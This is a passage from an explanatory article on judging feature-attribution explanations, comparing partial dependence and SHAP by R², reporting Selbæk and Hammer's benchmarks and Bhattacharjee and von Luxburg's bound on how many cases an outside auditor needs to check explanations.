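They prove that if the features are independent, the partial dependence curves add up to the best possible formula of this kind. In the loan example, with all eight inputs equally common, the curves give the best weighted sum found earlier, with coefficients of 3/4 for income and 1/4 each for savings and the guarantor. Its mean squared error is 1/16 and the variance of the decisions is 15/64, so R² is 11/15, or 0.73. The remaining 4/15 of the variance comes from interactions, which no sum of single-feature curves can reproduce. For the lamp with two switches,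 even the best sum has an R² of zero, so a low R² can be due to interactions in the model rather than a poor explanation.

Shapley values lead to the same formula for the loan rule. The approved applicant's income scores 11/24, but the average score for the four inputs with adequate income is 3/8, the same value that partial dependence gives. Averaging over these inputs therefore discards whatever was specific to her. For SHAP, R² measures how well the scores describe the model overall, not whether they correctly explain one decision.

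Selbæk and Hammer compared the methods on 13 real data sets and nine synthetic designs, using four types of model. When the features were independent, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, as the theorem predicts. On the real data, where features depend on each other, SHAP did best, and 48% of the results for methods other than partial dependence exceeded the best R² possible under independence.

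Dependence between features can favour SHAP over partial dependence. Suppose a model multiplies two features that always have the same value z, with mean 0 and variance 1, so its output is z². Partial dependence varies one feature and averages over the other, whose mean is zero, so both curves are flat and R² is 0. The marginal Shapley value of each feature is (z² − 1)/2. Adding the two values to the average output of 1 gives exactly z², so R² is 1. The Shapley curves fit because the two features are always equal in the data, even though varying either one alone has no effect on the average output.

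How researchers rebuild the predictions can matter more than the explanation. An obvious alternative is to take explained cases similar to the new one, average the totals of their SHAP scores, and add the base value. Since SHAP scores always add up to the prediction minus the base value, this just averages the model's predictions for the similar cases, and how each total is divided among the features has no effect. Replacing the approved applicant's scores of 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12 with 0, 0 and 5/8 would make no difference. Selbæk and Hammer therefore warn against this rule. Their own rule also involves a choice, since it uses 20 groups and they did not test other numbers. However, when they applied the same grouping directly to the model's outputs, without any explanation, it predicted the model less well than every explanation method, so the grouping alone does not account for the results.

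They also deliberately damaged explanations to test which quality measures would detect the damage. Infidelity, introduced by Yeh and colleagues, failed to detect curves with shuffled values. Measures that reward short or concentrated explanations even rated damaged explanations better than intact ones.

A high R² still does not show that the model uses the highlighted features. Suppose income and savings always go together, half the applicants have both, and the model looks only at income. For an applicant with both, the marginal formula gives income 1/2 and savings 0, while the conditional formula gives each 1/4. Both lists can be used to reconstruct the model's decisions in these records perfectly. R² increases with information about the output, which a correlated feature can provide even if the model ignores it.

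### What outsiders can check

Researchers who controlled the models ran the tests so far. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who has only a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the company's explanation for each. They treat an explanation as a simple rule and a region in which the rule is supposed to match the model. An explanation is bad if the rule and the model disagree on more than a set share, γ, of the cases in that region. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad.

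The main obstacle is the size of the regions. Let λ be the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers, and let ε be the larger of the two errors the auditor will tolerate, one in γ and one in the estimate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditor there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong with a probability of at least 1/3 if the number of cases is no more than

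$$n=\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}},$$

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the required number of cases therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. They also give a procedure that succeeds with a number of cases that grows in proportion to 1/λ, so the size of the regions really is the deciding factor.

An auditor can check a rule only on other cases that it covers. In the loan example, the explanation "adequate income and savings are enough" covers a quarter of the possible inputs. If all inputs are equally common, about 25 of 100 applicants have both, and a single refusal among them would disprove the explanation. If an explanation covers one applicant in a million, a sample of 100,000 will probably contain nobody else to check it on.

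Such small regions can be unavoidable. In one of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. If a linear rule within a ball is used to explain the label of a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. They expect saliency maps and LIME explanations of images to have the same problem, whereas anchors for tables with few features may be easy to check.

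The lower bound is for the worst case, so auditing some models will take far fewer cases. It also does not cover Shapley values, because they come with neither a region nor a rule. They are no easier to audit, because the auditor first has to decide what a list of Shapley values implies about other applicants.

AXE needs only the cases, the decisions and the explanations, all of which this auditor has. It avoids the bound because it checks a weaker claim, that the highlighted features predict decisions among real applicants. A lender who names a perfect proxy for race would pass. To find out whether the model uses race itself, the auditor must be able to change that field alone and rerun the model.
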